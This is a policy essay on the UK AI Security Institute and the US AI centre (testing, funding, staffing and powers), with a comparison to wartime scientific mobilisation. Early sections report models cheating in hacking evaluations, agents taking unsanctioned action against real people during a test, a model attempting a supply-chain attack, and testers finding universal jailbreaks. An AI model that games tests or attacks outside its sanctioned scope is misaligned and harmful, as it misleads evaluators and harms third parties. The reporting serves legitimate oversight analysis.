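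A quick test result can still be wrong. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, which can make a model look more capable than it is. It also found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes the agent's measured ability, so a test with a low limit can understate what the model can do.

AISI has had trouble containing the models too. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). It tightened its security and said on 1 October that some of the work remained. The incident shows that the government now runs a risk of its own by testing these systems, but not that AISI's engineers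 are worse than those at AI companies, which had similar failures that year.

The US centre has also produced test results. NIST lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, all Chinese models with downloadable weights. The centre and AISI tested Kimi K3 together and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. They had also jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models were released in late 2024.

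Every model evaluation on NIST's list since mid-2025 is of a Chinese model, so outsiders can't tell how quickly or how well the centre tests unreleased American ones. It makes sense for an American agency to test Chinese open-weight models, but anybody can download those.

The halt in publication that ABC News reported in November 2026 seems mainly to affect test results. The GLM-5.3 assessment must be later than 14 August, when the model came out. The centre has continued to publish guidance since it became CAISSI at the end of September, including a document on incidents during training and testing and a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on ways of measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

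### Whether companies change anything

AISI attacks a model's safeguards and tells the developer what worked. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Some were new routes to a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request. In March 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that before releasing their models, companies had addressed "a large number" of the flaws AISI found.

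Xander Davies of AISI told The New York Times that his team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips after about six hours. He said companies try to fix such problems and "report something back to us".

Beaumont, Narayan and Davies all had reason to present AISI's work as effective, so the companies' own accounts are useful. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had worked with AISI and CAISI to strengthen their safeguards. These reports are also some of the best public evidence that the American centre has influenced companies.

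AI models' safeguards have improved. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations, although they could still bypass the protections of every system they tested. AISI may have contributed to the improvement, but companies also have safety teams and commercial reasons to prevent misuse.

Fixing a safeguard is a fairly easy request for a company to meet. A much harder test would be whether it delayed a profitable model because AISI thought the model unsafe, and there seems to be no public example of that. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

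### Whether ministers use the findings

British ministers used AISI's specialist testing of Mythos within about two weeks of Anthropic announcing the model in April 2026. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses that once took rare expertise to spot. The law firm Wiggin notes that they cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

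Andy Burnham relied on AISI even more openly that November. He read MPs part of a letter in which its directors wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors were "highly uncertain" about this but found "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Prime Minister's Office announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

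Politicians often quote experts who support what they already want to do, so a quotation is weaker evidence than a changed decision. Ministers have so far used AISI's work for warnings, diplomacy and spending, but have not turned it into law. The MPs' committee noted that Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

In the United States, the centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation when the government buys AI. This is a practical but modest use of its work. By July 2026, the administration had reportedly bypassed the centre on larger questions.

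### Losing a key person

AISI lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer and two heads in just over a year, but its work has continued. In October 2026, the month after Jade Leung gave up her full-time roles, AISI posted six items on its blog, compared with three or four in October 2025. The six included two studies of biological AI models and a tool for tracking what an agent did during a long test.

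Studies take months, however, so many of the October posts must describe work begun while Leung and Geoffrey Irving were still there. Losing a senior scientist would later affect which problems are studied and whether other researchers apply, and those effects probably won't be clear until late 2027.

AISI's software is better evidence that its knowledge doesn't depend on a few people, because a new employee can run an old test from the code, although the code doesn't record every judgement behind the test. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024, and has since added tools for testing hacking skills, isolating agents and running experiments in controlling them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Nobody has to use it, so its spread is also a good sign of its quality.

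The American centre kept working through some of its leadership troubles, assessing GLM-5.3, for example, after the news of Chris Fall's resignation. But it has also lost staff, and without a published headcount, outsiders can't tell how many testers remain.

### What each government spends

AISI has far more money than the US centre, but the published figures cover different periods.

| Body | Amount | What it covers |
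|---|---|---|
| AISI | £360 million | Total government backing, as reported in May 2026 |
| AISI | £240 million | Four years from April 2026 |
| AISI | £120 million | Extra money announced in October 2026, period not stated |
| US centre | About $10 million | One year |

DSIT lists the £240 million in its research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30, which works out at £60 million a year. ABC News put the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies a budget of about $80 million, very close to £60 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used.

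The £360 million is probably the £240 million plus about £120 million for the years before April 2026. It can't include the extra £120 million, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported five months later, in October. If the government spread that extra £120 million over the same four years, AISI would have £90 million a year, about 12 times the American figure.

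Some accounts put the US centre's funding at $55 million, but the New York Times and ABC News both report $10 million. The lower figure also fits better with a centre that has stopped hiring. The $55 million may be for AI work across the whole of NIST, with the centre receiving only part of it, but that is a guess, and only the wording of the appropriation could settle it.

AISI has a budget of £60 million and about 250 staff, which is about £240,000 per person. More than 100 of the staff are technical, so the budget is less than £600,000 per technical employee. Neither figure measures pay, because the budget also covers expenses such as computing. AISI also runs a scheme that distributes up to £27 million, some of it from partners, to outside researchers.

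Spending per head can't be calculated for the US centre without a headcount. At AISI's rate of £240,000 a head, or about $323,000, the centre's $10 million would support 31 people. Six teams of about five would be very few people to cover hacking, biology, agents and standards, however good they were.

### The dispute over AISI's powers

AISI's critics mostly accept that its staff are capable but doubt that this is enough. AISI can't compel a company to hand over a model, explain how it trained the model or postpone a release. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the top models are made, and that the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

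In September 2026, the White House asked companies to hold new models back from AISI, which made the weakness of voluntary access obvious. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

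The interruption is usually put at 17 days, the time between Politico's 24 September report of the request and the Telegraph's 11 October report of its reversal. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarised the Telegraph's report. Anthropic had held back a model before 24 September, so AISI's interruption may have lasted longer.

AISI's main reply is that cooperation works. Beaumont wrote that developers keep coming back because its tests are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk", and Davies said that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Companies have fixed flaws, which supports this. But a good record with willing companies is weak evidence of what would happen with an unwilling one, and in September the obstacle was a foreign government that AISI's reputation did not deter.

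AISI has good reasons to keep some of its work secret. It can't publish a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot, and companies would stop sharing unreleased models if it leaked their secrets. But it could still publish when it received each model, how many serious flaws it reported and how many the company fixed before release. This information would help attackers very little and would let outsiders check the claims made on AISI's behalf.

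Proposals for reform differ over whether AISI should have regulatory powers. The campaign group ControlAI wants to make it an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* would make AISI independent of its department but give it no regulatory powers, because enforcement would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. The MPs' committee called AISI's work "invaluable", stressed that it is not a regulator, and listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British safeguards.

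It seems better to have a separate regulator that could require access and to leave the testing to AISI. Researchers could then still discuss an unfinished result with a company without starting a legal case. The law would have limited reach, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and Britain could realistically only make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A company facing both that condition and a conflicting request from the White House might release its model in Britain later.

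Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. For example, AISI could help private British firms become trusted testers and help set the requirements for firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure. They also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, which is a danger if the same hundred or so people have to take on every new task.

### What is missing is a comparison

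The public evidence shows that AISI does useful work, but not how much of that work would have happened without it. Companies might have found the flaws AISI found, or paid a specialist firm to look for them. Some of AISI's researchers might have done as much for safety inside a company.

The US centre is a poor comparison for AISI. It has about an eighth of the money, sits inside an older agency and has had much more political turmoil in the past few years. If AISI achieves more, its hiring methods could be the reason, but so could any of these differences.

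A better comparison would have AISI and an outside firm attack the same unreleased model separately, then compare the flaws they found. If AISI's team found serious ones that the firm and the developer had both missed, that would be strong evidence for keeping such people in government. A rougher test would compare the number of serious safeguard failures found after release in the models AISI did not see in September 2026 with the number in models it had tested. There are only a few unseen models, and they differ from the tested ones in other ways, so the result would be suggestive at best.

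## How this compares with the mobilisation of scientists in the Second World War

By October 1941, while the United States was still at peace, a new federal research programme had involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists. President Roosevelt had approved the programme 16 months earlier. The British AI taskforce had just over 30 technical researchers 13 months after its launch.

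Politicians who want to recruit AI researchers like to invoke the war, especially the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. But most of those physicists first took part through a less famous organisation, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), and few of them became government employees. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) quotes the two percentages of scientists "involved" from the official history by Irvin Stewart, who helped run OSRD. "Involved" may include part-time work, so the percentages probably overstate how many scientists had left their ordinary research.

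### Two national registers

Britain wasted many of its specialists in the First World War, when qualified people often served as ordinary soldiers. The government began to prepare seriously only after the Munich crisis of 1938, according to *Manpower*, the official history of wartime labour policy (Parker, 1957). The Ministry of Labour then opened the Central Register, a list of people with scientific and professional qualifications who were willing to serve if war came. By 22 July 1939 it had 6,456 volunteers for scientific research and 20,907 in general engineering, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record.

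The Register worked badly at first. Its officials knew how to classify industrial trades but could not judge scientists, and they had forgotten to ask applicants what they earned, so they could not tell whether a "manager" was on £500 a year or £5,000. Committees of experts took over the selection, which made the choices better but slower. Most people on the Register already had jobs, so officials had to find out whether their employers could spare them.

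In July 1940 the British government made registration compulsory for engineers, chemists, physicists and quantity surveyors. That November Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour, told MPs that the Register listed 28,423 scientists and that practically all of them were occupied (Hansard, 1940). He said its purpose was to move the best-qualified people who could be spared. By March 1944 more than 135,000 people had registered under the compulsory orders and nearly 40,000 others voluntarily (Hansard, 1944).

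The most useful reform was to hire better recruiters. From September 1940 the Register employed technical officers who, in Parker's words, "could speak the language of the scientific world". They visited firms, talked to the scientists they wanted, and often persuaded their employers to release them. They also interviewed science students before graduation and provisionally assigned them to the armed forces, government or industry. So although Britain compelled scientists to register, it relied heavily on persuasion to move those who already had jobs.

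The American list was the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel. The Civil Service Commission and a federal planning board set it up in 1940 because the government had no organised source of information about specialists, according to *O Cadastro Americano do Pessoal Científico e Especializado*, a Brazilian account of the Roster. Leonard Carmichael, the president of Tufts College, ran it, and his staff put scientists' details on punch cards. In a January 1941 letter, later sold by Swann Galleries, Roosevelt told Carmichael he was glad the Roster was "working out so well".

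In the summer of 1940, OSRD's leaders made a separate survey of universities' laboratories, staff and current research. They used it so much that people called it "the Bible". It probably helped them more than a list of individuals, because they wanted whole teams that could start work without moving.

### Contracts instead of government jobs

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who led the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation in Washington, took a one-page proposal to President Roosevelt on 12 June 1940. Fifteen days later he was chairing the new National Defense Research Committee. At their first meeting, on 2 July, its eight members began recruiting scientists, mostly people they knew. A year later Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which absorbed the committee and added medical research.

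The committee's most important early decision was to pay universities and companies for research instead of hiring researchers itself. In a typical weapons project, a section of civilian experts first defined a problem with military officers and suggested who could solve it. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. OSRD then sent the contractor a letter of intent, so work could start weeks or months before anybody signed the contract. By Bush's account, the whole process could take little more than a week.

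The contracts set a general objective and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers. They usually ran for a short period, such as six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Such contracts were new in 1940, when the federal government paid for very little outside research except in agriculture.

OSRD itself stayed fairly small, with 1,500 people at its peak, 850 of them full-time paid employees. One of its contractors, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), employed more than 4,000 people to develop radar. In all, OSRD spent $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars) on research and development through more than 2,500 contracts.

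| | OSRD and its predecessor | AISI and its predecessors | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from approval or announcement to a named leader | 15 days | 55 days | 98 days |
| Own staff | 850 full-time paid staff at peak | About 250 | No published total |
| Annual budget | $6.2 million in 1940–41; $142.5 million in 1942–43 | £60 million, or about $80 million | About $10 million |

In 2022 prices, the wartime budgets were roughly $100 million for the first year and $2.4 billion for the third. AISI therefore has nearly as much money as Bush's committee had before the United States entered the war, while the US centre has about a tenth as much. The gap with the third-year budget is much less meaningful, because OSRD was developing weapons and medicines and the two modern bodies mainly test other people's products.

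### Neither gain nor loss

OSRD's contracts followed a principle of "no gain, no loss". As Geiger explains, the government reimbursed universities for their direct costs and added an allowance for overheads, such as buildings and administration. The allowance was initially 50% of labour costs for universities and 100% for companies, according to Gross and Sampat's *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (2020).

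The principle applied to institutions, but it also solved the problem of individual pay. A physicist could stay on the university's payroll at the usual salary while the university billed the government, so the government did not have to fit the physicist into a civil service grade.

The arrangement was similar at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bomb. The University of California ran the laboratory's technical work under contract, according to *Manhattan District History Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y* (Truslow, 1973). If Los Alamos applied the principle of matching monthly pay exactly, a physicist who had earned $4,000 for a ten-month academic year would still have earned $400 a month. The total for a full year would have been $4,800 because the physicist worked two extra months.

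The table compares this hypothetical physicist with an AI engineer who gives up a $500,000 company pay package, the median discussed earlier, for the highest ordinary pay at either modern body.

| Move | Monthly pay before | Monthly pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist to Los Alamos | $400 | $400 | None |
| AI engineer to the US centre | About $41,700 | About $16,400 | 61% less |
| AI engineer to AISI | About $41,700 | About $16,300 | 61% less |

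If shares make up 40% of the company package, as assumed earlier, the engineer's cash pay would still fall by about a third.

A government could in principle revive the wartime rule of matching each recruit's previous salary. The rule was affordable in the 1940s because universities set the pay of most physicists. Today, matching technology company salaries would mean paying some engineers several times as much as the head of the organisation. The rule also preserves differences in previous pay between people who now do the same work.

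Employers could gain financially from the system even if their staff did not. After the war, OSRD's accountants reviewed overhead payments to its largest contractors and found that about half had received too much and about 10% too little. OSRD's division heads were typically volunteers, and Bush drew no government salary and kept his Carnegie job, according to *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Ian Hogarth's role at the British taskforce was also unpaid, although he had to sell shares.

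### Phone calls, deferments and student bursaries

The wartime programmes normally recruited through acquaintances, which was quick because American science was small enough for Bush and his colleagues to know, or know of, most of the best people. In May 1943, for example, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, unexpectedly phoned his friend David Hawkins, a young philosopher in California, and asked him to come to the laboratory (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Manhattan Project Spotlight*). Hawkins became an administrative aide and later wrote the laboratory's official history.

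Conscription made it easier to keep scientists. OSRD, the American wartime research agency, had an office that handled draft deferments for its own staff and its contractors' staff. A deferment let a man postpone military service because his civilian work was important. At least 15,000 scientists still served in the American armed forces during the war.

Britain had deferment schemes for university research workers and for many other occupations. Boards at the universities also decided which science students could finish their courses before being called up. They eventually set a limit of two years and three months for technical students in England.

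The British government also trained new specialists, though it started late. In the autumn of 1939 an electrical engineer who advised the Central Register warned that the country would run short of people in telecommunications. The Ministry of Labour did nothing, because government departments had counted only their immediate needs. By the following summer, radar had made the shortage acute. From 1941 the government paid for university places in subjects such as radio and engineering, six-month courses for people already in industry or the forces, and cadetships at technical colleges. By Parker's figures, the three schemes took in more than 14,000 people.

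Neither AISI nor the US centre has a training programme of that size. A two-year course that began in the autumn of 2023 would have produced its first graduates in 2025, soon enough to help, although managers may have thought training would take too long. Stopping AI companies from hiring the graduates would have been harder. Wartime students had to do national service, whereas a modern government would have to offer something more attractive than the companies do or require a few years' public service in return for the grant.

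### The return to civilian work

The system was quickly disbanded after the war. Oppenheimer left Los Alamos in October 1945, and MIT's Radiation Laboratory closed at the end of the year. Many scientists went back to their old research, and those who had worked under contract at their own universities did not have to change employers.

OSRD had always been temporary, but government money for scientists continued after the war. When OSRD closed, Time reported that scientists were acquiring "a new paymaster—the U.S. Army & Navy". The Navy had already signed research contracts worth $600,000 with MIT and $350,000 with the University of Chicago. Several of the teams OSRD had paid for became permanent, and some wartime laboratories survived, including Los Alamos, which passed to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California.

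### Hiring then and now

Roosevelt created OSRD by executive order, without a founding law, much as the US Commerce Department later created its AI centre by announcement. OSRD had the president's support, generous funding from Congress and the power to sign contracts. Contractors' staff were not federal employees, so OSRD could use them without appointing each one to the civil service.

Britain hired scientists and other academics directly into government, and did so quickly because it had prepared. Before the war, officials had asked universities to encourage their staff to volunteer for administrative jobs. Within a week or two of the war starting, some of them were working in Whitehall. AISI's class approvals use the same idea of doing the paperwork in advance.

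Wartime officials worried much less about conflicts of interest. The founding members of Bush's committee included the presidents of MIT and Harvard and a physicist from the California Institute of Technology. Those three universities later received 46% of OSRD's research spending. They had some of the best scientists in the country and two of them hosted very large laboratories, so their share does not prove favouritism. But an American official today would normally need a waiver to help decide on a contract for an outside employer. Critics at the time called Bush's committee an "end run" around the established authorities, and Bush later agreed.

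Borrowing staff was also simpler during the war. A contract let a scientist at General Electric or Western Electric work on a government problem without leaving the company. The modern American loan scheme excludes companies, and managers who join US Tech Force have to become federal employees. Some of this extra difficulty is justified, because a researcher borrowed from an AI company may have to judge whether that company's products are safe, a conflict of interest that a General Electric engineer improving a radar set did not face.

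The wartime US government was flexible about who could do secret work. Hawkins had belonged to the Communist Party until 1940, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, but still got a job at Los Alamos. Enrico Fermi was an Italian citizen when he led the construction of the first nuclear reactor in 1942. NIST could not employ a foreign AI researcher of the same standing at the US centre, even one who passed every security check.

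OSRD limited the risk by dividing up its secrets. The Harvard Crimson reported during the war that researchers could not tell how their work fitted into the general scheme. AISI can divide some of its testing work in a similar way. But wartime security also failed badly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with a British team, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. His case supports careful vetting, but not a rule based on nationality alone, since he was a British citizen by then.

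Wartime projects had little trouble keeping their scientists. A young man whose draft had been deferred because of his job risked being called up if he left, and few employers could offer him much more money. Most people also wanted to finish the work. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos late in 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but very few followed him. An AISI engineer, by contrast, can resign at any time and may double or triple their pay by doing so.

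The two periods differ most in how the jobs ended. OSRD's scientists had careers to return to and, like everyone else, had expected the emergency to end. Many of the AI talent surge's recruits lost their federal jobs in early 2025 with no employer to return to, although the work they had been hired to do remained. AISI awkwardly combines the two, giving its staff wartime-style fixed-term contracts for work with no obvious end.

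### A different market for scientists

The threat to the country's survival and the state's power to conscript people explain much of the wartime success, but not the figures for October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The United States had introduced a peacetime draft in 1940, but most leading physicists were probably too old for it. They joined because they expected war, thought the country was unprepared, and could join without losing their salaries or jobs.

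Some AI researchers have a similar motive. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving joined the British institute because they thought governments needed to deal with AI's risks soon. However, AI researchers disagree about how serious those risks are and whether governments or companies are better placed to reduce them. Physicists in 1941 did not have to choose between developing radar for the government and developing it for a company that wanted to sell it to the public first.

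The government was the main customer for what wartime scientists made. Gross and Sampat suggest that OSRD's methods may work best where the government is the final buyer and controls how people use the product. AI companies sell to a mass market and can do well without government approval. Anthropic's value passed $1 trillion in the same year as its dispute with the Defense Department.

Companies could bargain with the government even in wartime. The committee's first contracts let the government decide who would own any inventions, and several firms refused to sign. Stewart explained that the government was asking companies to take "their best men off their own problems" without knowing what rights they would keep. After long negotiations, the committee gave most companies first claim on patents in exchange for free use of the inventions for defence, but it could not get free use for all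 government purposes.

This is a much better parallel with AI than the usual story of scientists volunteering out of patriotism, because British officials also had to settle for less than they had asked for when they negotiated access to AI models in 2023. The wartime search for malaria drugs is an even closer parallel. Many drug companies took part without signing formal contracts, and officials created confidential categories so that the companies could submit compounds for testing without revealing them to competitors. AISI likewise keeps the secrets of several rival developers and depends on their continued willingness to cooperate.

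A wartime government had more options than a modern one if a company refused to cooperate. It could often take the problem to a university, because much of the underlying science was public and the best physicists already worked there. After Britain shared a new device for generating short radio waves in 1940, American officials built a radar programme around it at MIT. A modern government can also set up a university laboratory, but matching a leading AI company would take far more computing power than AISI's budget could buy. The government also could not test a company's unreleased model without that company's cooperation.

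So few people understand frontier AI that a well-connected recruiter can still know many of them, as Bush knew the physicists. This makes hiring faster, but it also leads to the same complaints as during the war, that insiders are hiring their friends.

### The Manhattan Project as publicity

A promotional video for US Tech Force compared the programme to the Manhattan Project and called it "America's coding renaissance", according to The Washington Times (2025). The comparison is weak. The Army ran the Manhattan Project to make one product for one customer. Officials were surveying sites for Los Alamos in November 1942, and the first bomb was tested 32 months later. Tech Force, by contrast, spreads its recruits across many agencies and projects.

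Tech Force's closest wartime equivalents are the two registers, because it too depends on a central list of candidates. The Central Register had trouble matching its names to jobs, and Tech Force had a similar problem in early 2026. In both cases, listing candidates was much easier than appointing them. Bevin's officials made progress by going out to talk to employers, and OPM eventually had to press agencies to hire.

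Tech Force is the latest of several programmes to invoke the Manhattan Project. Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid vaccines, explicitly drew on it, and a congressional task force on defence applied the wartime model to AI in 2020. Gross and Sampat argue that the Manhattan Project is often the wrong wartime model to copy, because it suits a single, well-defined goal, whereas OSRD ran dozens of programmes at once for different military users.

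Testing frontier AI is closer to OSRD's problem than to the Manhattan Project's, because it spans several subjects, including hacking, biology, the behaviour of agents and the strength of safeguards. A government that wanted to build its own frontier model would have a better reason to cite the Manhattan Project, but neither AISI nor the US centre has that job.

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, chose a more suitable comparison when he likened AISI's staff to the codebreakers at Bletchley Park. Like AISI's testers, who attack models' safeguards, the codebreakers worked for the government and looked for weaknesses in machines that others had built. They were also recruited partly through personal contacts at Oxford and Cambridge. But unlike AISI's staff, the codebreakers did not rely on the machines' owners for access, and no company was offering them several times their pay.

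### Whether to contract instead of hiring

OSRD's history supports an argument that governments should stop competing with AI companies for researchers and pay outside laboratories instead. The historian A. Hunter Dupree, quoted by Gross and Sampat, called the research contract "the glue which held the whole system together". These laboratories could set their own salaries and hire without a civil service competition. Researchers could keep their jobs, and the government could end a contract that produced nothing useful.

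Contracts let the government use people it could not hire, but they would not necessarily be cheap. With the wartime overhead allowance of 50% for universities, the professor on $240,000 in the earlier example of a loan to NIST would cost $360,000 a year. A company engineer on $500,000 would cost $1 million with the 100% allowance for industry. The US centre's whole annual budget would pay for about 27 such professors or ten such engineers, compared with 39 of its own employees at the federal pay ceiling with ordinary benefits.

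Choosing a contractor is also harder than it was for Bush. OSRD could contract with whichever laboratory was best at the work. For AI, that would often be one of the companies whose models the government wants to check. Paying OpenAI to test its own models would not provide an independent check, and hiring Anthropic to test them would give a competitor access to commercial secrets. Universities, non-profits and specialist testing firms are better candidates, but many have less computing power, and some also want to sell their services to AI companies.

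The US government still needed its own experts when it contracted out wartime research. Civilian scientists led OSRD at every level, choosing the problems, judging the proposals and deciding which projects to continue. A department with one frontier AI researcher, like DSIT in June 2023, could have signed contracts with the best laboratories in the world and struggled to judge their work. When the contracts ended, it could also have lost much of what the contractors had learned.

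AISI has in practice built something like a small OSRD. It funds outside researchers while its own staff test unreleased models. This division seems sensible, since work on better testing methods, or on how to keep AI systems under human control, can go to a university that lets its researchers publish. Tests that involve several companies' secrets or classified information about weapons are better kept inside government.

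The US centre could copy this arrangement more easily than it could match AISI's headcount, especially as some of the best researchers in America are foreign citizens whom it cannot employ. Contracts would let it use their work on problems that don't require secret information. But on its present budget, each contract would leave less money for its own testers, and it would still need enough of them to check the contractors' work.
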